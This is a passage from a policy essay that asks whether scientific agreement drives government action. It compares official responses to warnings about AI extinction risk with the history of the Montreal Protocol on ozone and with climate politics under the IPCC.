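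Within about ten weeks of calling the danger a hoax, Trump had endorsed guardrails against some of it. No new scientific agreement explains the change. Both leaders had a chance to discuss AI at summits, and the summer's break-ins gave them a problem to address. Human control over weapons is also easier to agree on than a limit on how capable AI may become. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had similarly agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

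In each of these cases, governments accepted strong language or modest steps when they had to give up little. The European Commission, which renewed its call for global rules that September, has few leading AI developers of its own to restrain. None of the governments that spoke of catastrophe has agreed to stop building more capable systems. This is roughly what one would expect if governments give more weight to what they would have to give up than to scientific opinion. But there has been no case in which scientists agreed about extinction and governments still had to give up a lot to act, so it is hard to tell from AI alone whether the sacrifice or the scientific disagreement holds them back.

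### How governments received the assessments

A government that wanted to act on the best available science would presumably support the bodies that review it. About 30 countries and international organizations, including Britain, China and the European Union, backed the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The United States had backed the previous edition but declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* in February 2026. American officials had commented on earlier drafts, but the government did not publicly explain its decision.

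The United States was more open about its reasons for opposing the UN panel. In the same month, the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to the Associated Press. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that governing AI was not a matter for the UN to dictate. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council the previous September that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI.

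This objection is about who has authority over AI. The American delegate did not argue that the science was too unsettled for a panel to review, and there were no findings to dispute because the panel's members had not yet met. The objection also does not apply well to this panel, which can neither make nor recommend rules. A government might still oppose such a panel if it expected the findings to lead to demands for rules, and it would then have reason to object before they appeared.

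The votes for the panel are weak evidence that governments accept extinction warnings. China and many other countries supported a panel that cannot bind them and is not allowed to examine military uses of AI. They gave up nothing by supporting it, and some may have found it a convenient way to isolate the United States.

Hedged findings do not seem to have helped the administration much either. The 2026 Safety Report describes the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control as "unusually ambiguous", a phrase Veiga quotes when explaining the debate to newspaper readers. An official could have cited the report in September as scientific support for rejecting the warnings. Nobody mentions it in the reported replies, so its caution can have had little to do with how the administration defended itself. That caution may matter more to governments that read such reports and take them seriously.

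### Stated reasons and real ones

Officials gave these reasons in public, and people often have other reasons than the ones they give. Basu suggests that Trump might have been drawn to AI by, among other things, a booming stock market, visible construction of data centers and power plants, and the attention of rich men competing to influence him. The November elections gave both parties a reason to exaggerate. Michael had his own dispute with Anthropic. He had helped lead the Pentagon's negotiations with the company over limits on military use of its models, and when they failed, the department declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain. The two sides were in court when he dismissed a warning from a former Anthropic employee.

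The race with China could be partly a pretext. Trump wrote on September 14 that Xi had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, but Stan points out that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this, and Xi's warning in July suggests otherwise. If fear of China were the whole explanation, the administration should welcome a limit that both sides could verify, whereas a government that wanted growth for its own sake would find reasons to reject even a limit that China kept. The new dialogue will show whether the administration welcomes such a limit.

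A government's actions are better evidence of its reasons than its statements are. In June 2026 the administration, citing security concerns, forced Anthropic to disable a new model, a move that PBS's *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive* (2026) calls unprecedented. This was close to the kind of exceptional measure that securitization theorists describe, and the administration took it for national security without waiting for AI researchers to agree. It evidently had the power to stop a company from running an advanced system and was willing to use it, so a general reluctance to interfere does not explain its refusal in September.

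Scientific dissent may still have mattered in private. An adviser could have told the president that serious researchers consider the danger negligible, which might have made him more comfortable using a word like "hoax". Officials who half believed the warning might have pressed harder for restraint if no respected scientist had rejected it. Memoirs and internal records could eventually show whether dissent had such effects.

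## Did the ozone treaty wait for scientific agreement?

Memoirs and records of that kind exist for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Ozone is a form of oxygen that, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can damage DNA and cause cancer. The treaty limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable chemicals that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. Governments signed it after scientists had largely agreed on how CFCs could destroy ozone, but before anyone had proved that CFCs were doing so. They therefore didn't wait for full agreement, as they should have if scientific disagreement keeps governments from acting on dangers to everyone.

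| Date | State of the science | State of policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland propose that CFCs destroy ozone | No controls |
| 1976 | US National Academy of Sciences supports the theory and expects a 7.5% loss | The academy advises delay; federal agencies propose an aerosol phase-out anyway |
| 1978–1979 | The academy's estimate rises to 16.5%; a British report doubts such figures | The United States bans most CFC aerosols |
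| 1982–1984 | The academy's estimates fall | International talks on controls stall; CFC production grows |
| 1985 | Farman and colleagues report the Antarctic ozone hole | The Vienna Convention provides for research but no controls |
| 1986 | International scientists publish a joint assessment | American industry accepts international controls; formal talks begin |
| September 1987 | The cause of the hole is unsettled | 24 states sign the Montreal Protocol |
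| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports losses over the northern hemisphere and blames CFCs for the hole | Pressure grows for a complete phase-out |
| 1989–1990 | The treaty's first assessment finds the 1987 limits inadequate | Governments agree in London to phase out CFCs |

### From hypothesis to deadlock

In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying emissions from NASA's rockets, worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone for decades. They knew of hardly any chlorine up there. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found a source, as Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the treaty, recounted in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), his testimony to a Senate committee. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift upward until ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine,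 which then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom that the first one used up, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland predicted that growing use of CFCs could reduce stratospheric ozone by 7–13% over the next century, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992).

Other scientists and the chemical industry attacked the paper, which condemned a valuable product based on a theory. A year earlier, James Lovelock and his colleagues, who had measured the gases in the air, had written that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard" (*(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*). Nineteen companies set up a joint research program, which eventually spent at least $20 million.

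American regulators still acted quickly. In June 1975 Oregon became the first state to ban CFCs in spray cans, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. A month later the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected an environmental group's request for action, citing insufficient evidence. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences backed the theory but advised the government to postpone regulation. Two federal agencies proposed a phase-out the next month anyway, and the ban on most CFC aerosols took effect in October 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps.

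Spray cans were easy to give up because shoppers could buy a pump or a roll-on instead. Congress had also set a low standard of proof, so officials did not have to show that CFCs had harmed anyone. From 1977, the Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to affect the stratosphere and so endanger health.

The estimates then swung widely. The academy put the eventual loss of ozone at 7.5% in 1976 and at 16.5% in 1979. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) noted that a British government report called such calculations doubtful. By 1982 the academy had lowered its figure to 5–7%, and by 1984, according to Reason, it thought that total ozone might even increase. The public lost interest. Manufacturers found new uses for CFCs, and production rose above its level before the aerosol bans. In March 1985 governments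 signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research, monitoring and cooperation but, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* points out, contained no controls.

The early 1980s give the most support in the ozone story to the idea that scientific disagreement can delay action. But some governments had banned CFC aerosols when scientists knew even less. By then those countries had already made the easiest cut, and their remaining uses of CFCs, such as refrigeration and electronics, were harder to replace. The industry was also lobbying against controls. Scientific disagreement, the difficulty of replacing CFCs and the lobbying could each explain the delay.

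### What scientists had settled by September 1987

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that early-spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too far-fetched. American and Japanese satellites had also observed the region, but by Benedick's account their computers automatically rejected readings so far below the models' predictions.

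About 150 scientists from several countries worked on a joint assessment of the ozone layer, with sponsors including NASA, the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme and the European Commission. In 1979 the American and British governments had each cited their own national report, and the two differed on how far to trust the estimates of ozone loss. From 1986 negotiators on both sides of the Atlantic could use the joint assessment, which ran to nearly 1,100 pages. Benedick considers this common body of data and analysis a prerequisite for the political agreement.

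Formal negotiations began in December 1986, and 24 states signed the Protocol on September 16, 1987, according to Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019). The signatories agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers.

By then few atmospheric scientists doubted that CFCs reached the stratosphere and released chlorine that could destroy ozone. They generally expected the ozone layer to thin eventually if emissions kept growing, but they did not know by how much or how soon, because each refinement of the models changed the answer. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. If emissions stayed at existing levels, the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years.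 The few measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level even showed a decrease.

The cause of the Antarctic hole was also unsettled. Benedick recalls that during the negotiations most scientists regarded it as an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause. IISD gives the hole more weight, crediting its discovery with pushing governments toward controls, and *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements*, a paper by atmospheric scientists, credits the discovery with the treaty's rapid adoption.

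Both versions can be right if the hole influenced the negotiators without changing the formal case for controls, which rested on projections of global loss. After an unpredicted 40% loss of ozone, it was harder to believe that the models overestimated the danger, even without knowing what had caused the hole. Benedick also had some reason to play down the hole's influence, because a treaty based on theory alone makes its diplomats look better.

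Alan Miller, an environmental attorney, also helped shape the American position. According to Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, Miller's petition to the EPA compelled the government to draw up a plan for the ozone layer long before the science was certain. Under the Clean Air Act's standard of proof, opponents could not defeat such a petition simply by showing that scientists still disagreed.

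### Doubt as an excuse

Benedick writes that some governments used uncertainty "as an excuse for delaying decisions". The European Community led the opposition to controls. It relied largely on data from a few chemical companies, including Britain's ICI and France's Atochem, whose executives often sat on official delegations. During the talks, the Americans came across an official European instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Britain stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had discovered the ozone hole, for what Benedick calls obvious political motives. American chemical manufacturers replaced the funding because they wanted the question resolved one way or the other.

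Opponents inside the Reagan administration tried late in the negotiations to reverse the American position. They belittled the science and claimed that people could solve the problem by wearing hats and sunglasses. Congress, the press and scientists ridiculed them, and Reagan personally decided in favor of strong controls.

This account comes from one side's chief negotiator, and his opponents would no doubt describe themselves differently. But the details suggest that doubt did serve as a pretext, and that it delayed agreement without deciding the outcome. The European governments signed in 1987, when they could still have said truthfully that the theory was unproven. An excuse apparently becomes much less useful once a major trading partner, its legislature and part of its industry have stopped accepting it.

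### How later findings tightened the treaty

About two weeks after the signing, scientists on an expedition to Antarctica reported high levels of chlorine there and the worst seasonal loss of ozone so far. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group, published a review of all the measurements. The panel found small but significant losses between 1969 and 1986 over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan, and attributed the Antarctic hole to CFCs and halons. Within weeks DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them.

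The findings also showed that the treaty was too weak. The natural concentration of chlorine over Antarctica is about 0.6 parts per billion. Human emissions had tripled it without any visible effect on ozone, but the hole appeared when the concentration reached somewhere above two parts per billion. By 1988 it was about three parts per billion and rising. Governments had negotiated under threshold uncertainty without realizing it, and chlorine had passed the threshold years before they signed the treaty.

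Halving emissions could not bring the concentration back down, because CFCs last so long. If *E* is the amount that people emit each year, *S* the amount already in the air and τ the average lifetime of a molecule in years, then

yearly change in *S* = *E* − *S*/τ.

The longer-lived CFCs typically have a lifetime of 100 years, so about 1% of the stock breaks down each year. If emissions add 6% a year, cutting them in half still adds 3%, three times what breaks down, and the stock keeps growing. Emissions would have to fall by five-sixths to hold it steady. Even if emissions stopped, the human-made part of the chlorine would take about 54 years to fall from 2.4 parts per billion to 1.4, bringing the total, including the natural background, to two. The real mixture of gases is more complicated, but anyone who accepted two parts per billion as the limit had to conclude that almost all production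 must end.

The treaty had a procedure for acting on such news. Its members set up panels on atmospheric science, on environmental effects, and on technology and economics, which published their first assessments in 1989. The panels have reported about every four years since, with a short synthesis of the main findings for negotiators. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes the panels as formally subordinate to the treaty's political bodies but still scientifically authoritative and impartial. It concludes, however, that the design of such committees matters but seldom decides the outcome, since the climate regime also has a sophisticated advisory body and has been less successful.

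The technology panel probably did as much to tighten the treaty as the scientific one. Atmospheric chemists could tell ministers how far emissions had to fall, but ministers also needed to know whether hospitals could still refrigerate vaccines without CFCs. Companies that made and used CFCs might have objected that the chemicals were hard to replace, but they helped document how to replace them. Their engineers took part in the assessments and could report which substitutes worked. In early 1989, fifteen producers also sponsored a study by more than 50 scientists of how safe the proposed replacements would be for people and the atmosphere, and the panels drew on it.

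In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, along with halons and some other chlorine compounds. They also created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Early in the talks, an Indian diplomat had told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution". His objection was about who should pay, and a better assessment of the chemistry would not have resolved it.

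Politicians sometimes acted ahead of the scientific panels. In February 1992 a NASA aircraft detected record levels of an ozone-destroying form of chlorine over Canada and New England, which suggested that an Arctic hole might soon open. Within two days the US Senate voted 96–0 to bring the American phase-out forward from 2000 to 1995, according to *Why the U.S. Should Withdraw from the Montreal Protocol* (Ellsaesser, 1997). The hole did not appear that year, which NASA attributed to a warm winter, but governments still adopted the faster schedule that November.

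Ellsaesser presents the episode as an example of hysteria. Ten years after the United States signed the treaty, he was still urging it to withdraw. By then such dissent had little influence, because the dissenters were few, the assessments contradicted them and companies had already invested in substitutes.

The ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 Antarctic hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). Weather made the 2026 hole worse, but NOAA (2026) considers the long-term recovery on track.

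### Why governments signed

The main explanations of the treaty differ over how much scientists contributed. Peter Haas treats ozone as a leading example of an epistemic community. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Molina, Rowland, Cicerone, Stolarski and Farman as members of his network, along with Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. Haas's account helps to explain why the American government pressed for controls without proof of harm, because people who believed the theory were writing its policy. But the account is a little circular, since a network that includes the chief negotiator is almost certain to influence the negotiations. Farman's case also shows that expertise has limited influence without access to policymakers. He worked for a British institution and made the most alarming discovery, but his own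 government continued to oppose controls.

Benedick gives more credit to diplomacy. He insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science, because opponents could use any exaggeration against it, and he wanted a treaty that its members could revise as uncertainty narrowed. The second point seems particularly sound, because it let governments sign the same treaty without agreeing on a forecast. A government that doubted the theory in 1987 could accept a moderate cut knowing that it could argue for looser limits if the theory failed, while one that feared the worst could expect to tighten them.

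The political scientist Karen Litfin doubts that facts alone moved governments. Her *Ozone discourses* (1994) argues that "knowledge brokers" stood between the scientists and the politicians and chose how to present the findings. The India Environment Portal review *Science backs the politically correct* contrasts her emphasis on framing and interpretation with Haas's approach. Litfin can explain why American and European officials read the same assessment and drew opposite conclusions. She can also explain how the ozone hole might have mattered before anyone knew its cause, since it made the danger easy to picture. Her approach is less helpful for explaining March 1988, when new measurements persuaded even companies that had reason to prefer another interpretation.

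Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone regime, puts more weight on the assessments. In his account, a decade of competing reports gave negotiators no firm basis for a treaty. The international assessment of 1986 then provided an authoritative statement of the risk, and the technology panels later showed what industry could do. His account fits the dates well and supports the idea that hedged or conflicting findings weaken the case for a treaty. But the 1986 assessment still contained a great deal of uncertainty. The main change was that governments no longer had rival official assessments.

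Others think that economic interests produced the treaty. A few large chemical companies made CFCs, so negotiators needed the consent of only a few firms, which were also the most likely to profit from substitutes. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that corporations played a central part because they controlled the technology, and he criticizes the usual picture in which governments regulate and industry merely adapts. The US government also estimated that the treaty's benefits, chiefly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be many times its costs, and that controls would be worthwhile even if no other country joined.

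Proof was unnecessary because the ratio was so favorable. If avoiding the damage was worth fifty times what the controls cost, a 2% chance that the theory was right was enough to justify them. But nobody could have estimated the deaths from skin cancer without the chemists' projections of ozone loss. On this question, the scientists told the government what its interests were, much as Haas's general theory predicts.

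Most of the substitutes for CFCs came after the treaty was signed, which also counts against the simplest version of the interest-based account, in which governments signed because substitutes had made it cheap to do so. In 1987 the treaty's targets were still beyond the best available technology. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington, and AT&T helped to develop a solvent from citrus fruit that could clean circuit boards. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, had accepted international controls in September 1986, a year before the treaty, and Benedick attributes this to the growing scientific consensus.

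So governments agreed to the first cut before they had either proof of harm or a full set of substitutes. They had both by the time they agreed to a complete phase-out in 1990. Because the proof and the substitutes arrived within about two years of each other, it is hard to say which mattered more. DuPont's decision so soon after the Trends Panel reported suggests that the proof had its own effect, though probably a much smaller one if DuPont had had no substitutes to sell.

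### Emergency or ordinary regulation?

Some people did describe ozone loss as a threat to survival. Hadly (2018), in *Making America great again requires acting on scientific knowledge*, remembers reading in the *New Yorker* at 15 that CFCs might end life on earth. Looking back, González and Zaelke (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, write that policymakers faced an "existential risk". But according to Benedick, environmental groups generally avoided apocalyptic language at the time, and so did his delegation.

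Scholars disagree about whether governments ever securitized ozone depletion. According to the University of Tübingen's *Securitisation and the Environment*, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde of the Copenhagen School thought that nobody had successfully securitized the environment at the global level, because the responses stayed within ordinary politics. It also reports Maria Julia Trombetta's opposing view that ozone became a political issue through securitization, and that the Copenhagen School misses such cases because it takes its idea of an exceptional measure from the military. Hough argues in *Ecological Security* that fear of skin cancer and cataracts did much to push ozone up the international agenda, but he also finds that few governments have treated environmental problems as urgent security matters.

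Trombetta is right that the treaty was unusual, because governments had never before agreed to restrict profitable products worldwide over damage that nobody had yet proved. But they used production limits, schedules and a fund, and no government suspended its normal procedures. The US Senate ratified the treaty in the usual way. By the definition used here, ozone was probably not a macrosecuritization, though alarm about health helped get it onto the agenda. In *Environmental Security Deconstructed*, de Wilde observes that institutions tend to move a danger back into ordinary politics, and the assessment panels did this with ozone early on.

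Treating ozone as a matter of ordinary politics may even have helped the treaty. *The Securitization of Global Environmental Policy* (2022), which compares ozone with climate, forests and the 1992 Rio conference, concludes that the language of security raises the stakes of an issue but also provokes conflict. A European minister could accept a cut in CFCs without conceding that humanity was in danger, and a skeptic could call the cut a sensible precaution against skin cancer.

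### How AI differs

The ozone treaty gives some hope to people who want governments to act on AI before scientists agree. It shows that governments can agree to a treaty without proof of harm and while some people still dissent, and that the treaty can start with a modest limit. However, ozone negotiators had three things that AI negotiators lack.

Scientists could disagree about what chlorine would do to the ozone layer in fifty years and still measure how much of it was in the air. Once they had found that the damage began at roughly two parts per billion, negotiators could use that threshold to set a schedule for factories. Detecting the damage still took luck and good instruments. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* calculates that today's satellites could have detected it as early as the late 1950s, about thirty years before the discovery of the hole. For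 AI, officials can count chips or test what a model does, but they have no way to measure how close a system is to escaping control.

They also had an identified cause. CFCs do not occur naturally in the stratosphere, so by 1988 chemists could trace the chlorine to particular products and companies. The UN panel and its critics could not agree even on what caused the break-in at Hugging Face, and a problem with training methods would call for different rules than one company's carelessness.

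Finally, manufacturers could replace CFCs. Refrigerator buyers didn't care which gas kept their food cold, and no state expected to dominate its rivals by making more CFCs. With AI, customers pay for the ability to plan and act without supervision, which is the same ability that worried researchers fear. Narrower systems might do much of the same work, but a government that expects the most capable AI to bring wealth and military strength will not regard them as equivalent.

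Measurement also helps keep a treaty in force. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, warn that unexpected new emissions of several CFCs and related gases are undermining the Protocol. Scientists could discover those emissions because the gases mix into air that anyone can sample, but air sampling would not reveal that a company had secretly trained a forbidden AI system.

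## What did scientific agreement change in climate politics?

Governments signed the ozone treaty before scientists had proof that CFCs were doing damage. On climate change, by contrast, scientists went from cautious to almost unanimous about the main cause over three decades, while giving up fossil fuels remained expensive. If scientific disagreement were the main obstacle, governments should have accepted steadily firmer emissions limits as scientists came to agree.

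### Six findings and what governments did next

The scientists' conclusions reached ministers through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988 to assess climate science. In *IPCC*, McSweeney (2021) collects the sentence on human causation from each of the panel's six assessments.

| Assessment | Finding on human causation | What governments did next |
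|---|---|---|
| 1990 | People are "capable of raising" the average temperature | They adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | The US Senate set conditions for any treaty in July 1997; governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol that December |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the recent warming | The United States rejected Kyoto, which took effect without it in 2005 |
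| 2007 | "Very likely" | The 2009 Copenhagen summit ended without a binding treaty |
| 2013 | "Extremely likely" that human influence is the dominant cause | They adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015; the United States left in 2020 and returned in 2021 |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet | Russia vetoed a climate resolution in the Security Council; the United States left Paris again and gave notice to leave the 1992 convention |

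American support for climate action was widest in the early 1990s, when the evidence for human-caused warming was weakest. In 1990 the IPCC was certain that a natural greenhouse effect warms the Earth, but it expected that unequivocally detecting the human contribution would take a decade or more, according to Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021). Two years later the Senate approved the climate convention 92 to 0, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The convention committed its members to preventing dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions.

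The 1995 finding did affect the Clinton administration's position. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* still had a section headed "There are still many uncertainties", yet the following July the administration's representative, Timothy Wirth, told a conference in Geneva that the science was convincing and that the United States now favored binding targets. A year later the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which opposed any treaty that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Robert Byrd took the warming more seriously than Chuck Hagel did, but they could sponsor the same text because neither condition concerned the science.

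When President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, he wrote to four senators that it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would hurt the economy. He also cited incomplete knowledge of what causes climate change and how to solve it. He then asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the science. The academy broadly agreed with the IPCC that June, but Bush did not change his mind about the protocol.

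The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided the Senate's objection by asking every country for a target and letting each choose its own. Since then the American position has changed with the presidency, even as the evidence for human causation has grown stronger. Trump withdrew from the agreement, Biden rejoined it, and Trump withdrew again, effective January 27, 2026 (United Nations, *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)*, 2025). The United States will also leave the 1992 convention on February 27, 2027 (United Nations, *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)*, 2026), and is the first country to announce that it will do so. At the November 2026 climate talks in Turkey, Democrats who had just won congressional elections promised that the country would rejoin the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at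 COP31*, 2026).

### How the panel arrives at a sentence

The IPCC uses volunteer authors to assess what other scientists have published, and does no research of its own. Its 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors from 66 countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2021). Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the last. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. In 2021 about 300 delegates did this online over 11 meeting days, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021).

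IPCC authors have to use fixed terms for how sure they are. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. Confidence, from "very low" to "very high", is a judgement of whether a finding is valid, based on the quality of the evidence and on how far the evidence and the experts agree. Likelihood is a probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "extremely likely" at least 95%. Authors should normally give a likelihood only if their confidence is high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they describe both and assign neither confidence nor likelihood. They may not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

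In 2013, for example, the IPCC called it "extremely likely that human influence has been the dominant cause" of the warming observed since the mid-20th century. "Dominant" means that people caused more than half of the warming. The IPCC judged the evidence and agreement strong enough for high confidence, so its rules allowed it to give a probability without stating the confidence separately. "Extremely likely" leaves at most a 5% chance for all other explanations combined, compared with up to 10% in the equivalent sentence in 2007 and up to about a third in 2001. A minister can therefore see from the wording how much the doubt has shrunk, which a statement that expert opinion varies would not show.

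Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest authors write down their own estimates before the group discusses them. Where the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact without using the scales.

The IPCC's 2021 draft stated that human influence had warmed the climate system, and several governments asked for stronger wording. Luxembourg proposed adding "unequivocally", with support from France, Britain, Jamaica and others, while Saudi Arabia, China and India objected. Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that delegates compromised by replacing "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land", where human influence was beyond doubt. Saudi Arabia still objected to "unequivocally". The co-chair replied that this was a statement of fact, and Saudi Arabia accepted it after a small editorial change.

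Line-by-line approval gives reluctant governments a chance to weaken the science, and it is often criticized for this. Here it also let other governments strengthen the wording, and it put every member government, including oil exporters, on record as accepting the result. The new sentence claimed less than the 2013 one, since it no longer said that people were the dominant cause of warming. But the IPCC separately gave a best estimate that people had caused 1.07°C of warming since the late 19th century, which is practically all of it.

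The IPCC is much less certain about how bad climate change could get than about its cause. Scientists' estimated range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide hardly narrowed between 1979 and 2013, when the IPCC put it at 1.5–4.5°C. The IPCC narrowed the range to 2.5–4°C only in 2021. It also became less sure that the Atlantic currents that carry warm water toward Europe would not collapse. In 2013 it called an abrupt collapse this century "very unlikely", but in 2021 it had only "medium confidence" that there would be none. Governments thus adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, when scientists agreed about the cause of the danger but their estimates of its size still differed by a factor of three.

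### Counting the agreement

The IPCC's wording shows what a group of authors could jointly defend. Other researchers have tried to measure agreement in the wider profession by counting papers, starting with the historian Naomi Oreskes in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004). She examined 928 abstracts published between 1993 and 2003. Three-quarters explicitly or implicitly accepted that humans were causing climate change, a quarter dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position, and none rejected it. Her sample includes papers from the eight years before Bush called the state of knowledge incomplete.

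John Cook and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2013, with volunteers who rated 11,944 abstracts. About two-thirds of the abstracts took no position on the cause of warming. Of those that did,

32.6 / (32.6 + 0.7 + 0.3) ≈ 97%

endorsed human causation, where the three figures are the percentages of all abstracts that endorsed it, rejected it and called it uncertain. The team also asked authors to rate their own papers, and got the same 97%. Mark Lynas and colleagues (2021) then took a random sample of 3,000 from about 88,000 papers published since 2012. They found four that were skeptical, and a keyword search for skeptical papers in the whole collection turned up 28. They put the consensus above 99%.

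David Legates and colleagues criticized the Cook study for counting papers that blamed people for some warming without saying how much. By their reading, only 41 of the 11,944 abstracts stated that people had caused most of it. They are right that the 97% covers a rather weak claim. But leaving the human share out of an abstract is not dissent, and biologists seldom restate the theory of evolution in their abstracts either. By Cook's own ratings, 64 of the 73 abstracts that gave some idea of the human share put it above half.

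The economist Richard Tol argued that the volunteers had made errors and that correcting them would lower the figure to about 91%. Cook's team replied that his correction implied that about 300 more papers rejected human causation, and nobody had been able to find them. Tol had no doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supported human causation, so they disagreed about how large the majority was.

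Counts of published papers would also miss any dissenters whose work journals rejected, but surveys of climate scientists have produced similar results, generally between 90% and 100%, with higher figures among those who publish most on climate. The geographer Mike Hulme objected that the 97% figure obscures how complicated the issue is. This seems the most important criticism for policy, because all three studies measured agreement about the cause, and a person can accept the cause and still oppose a carbon tax.

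### How doubt was organized

The public heard much more disagreement than these counts suggest, partly because some people worked to produce it. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and Erik Conway trace the effort to a few physicists with distinguished Cold War careers, including Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer. Seitz had run a research program for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. Members of the group disputed the dangers of smoking, acid rain, CFCs and then carbon dioxide. Oreskes and Conway think the physicists' motive was mainly political, since each danger was an argument for regulating markets.

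Opponents of the 1995 finding of a "discernible human influence" on climate soon attacked the procedure that had bound governments to it. Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the chapter behind the finding, had revised his text in response to comments, including some from governments. In June 1996 Seitz accused him in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review. Santer and his co-authors replied that the IPCC's rules had required the revisions.

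Some of the companies involved knew that the science was more settled than they publicly suggested. The Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, lobbied against emission limits and stressed the uncertainties in climate science. In 1995 its scientific advisers wrote in an internal draft that the warming effect of greenhouse gases was well established and that contrarian theories were unconvincing. The coalition left the criticism of those theories out of the version it circulated. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory partly as getting average citizens to recognize uncertainties in climate science.

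The pollster Frank Luntz gave Republicans similar advice in a memo from about 2002. He warned that voters would change their views if they came to believe the science was settled, and told politicians to keep "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". He thought the scientific debate was closing against Republicans but had not yet closed. In 2019 he told a Senate committee that he had been wrong and asked people to stop using the memo.

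These documents are good evidence that doubt served as a pretext, but weaker evidence that it decided policy. Luntz evidently thought that doubt influenced voters, and experiments have since tested whether hearing about a consensus changes people's minds. But he did not rely on doubt alone. In the same memo, he called "international fairness" the "emotional home run", because Americans would insist that China, India and Mexico join any treaty. The Senate had already used that argument in a 95–0 vote.

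### The objections that outlasted the doubt

Plain denial has since become less common, at least where researchers have measured it. *The New Climate Denial* (2024), a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, analyzed climate claims from YouTube channels that reject mainstream views. Claims that warming is not happening or that people are not causing it fell from 65% of the total in 2018 to 30% in 2023. The rest were that the effects are harmless, that solutions won't work, or that climate scientists and activists are unreliable. The last of these is still an attack on science, so the figures overstate the shift toward arguments about policy.

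When Trump announced in 2017 that he would leave the Paris Agreement, he spoke of lost jobs and of the freedom it gave China and India. He also cited a climate projection, saying the agreement would lower temperatures by only a fifth of a degree by 2100. Researchers at MIT, whose work the White House had cited, said he had misunderstood it. Still, his objection that the agreement would lower temperatures too little makes sense only if emissions cause warming.

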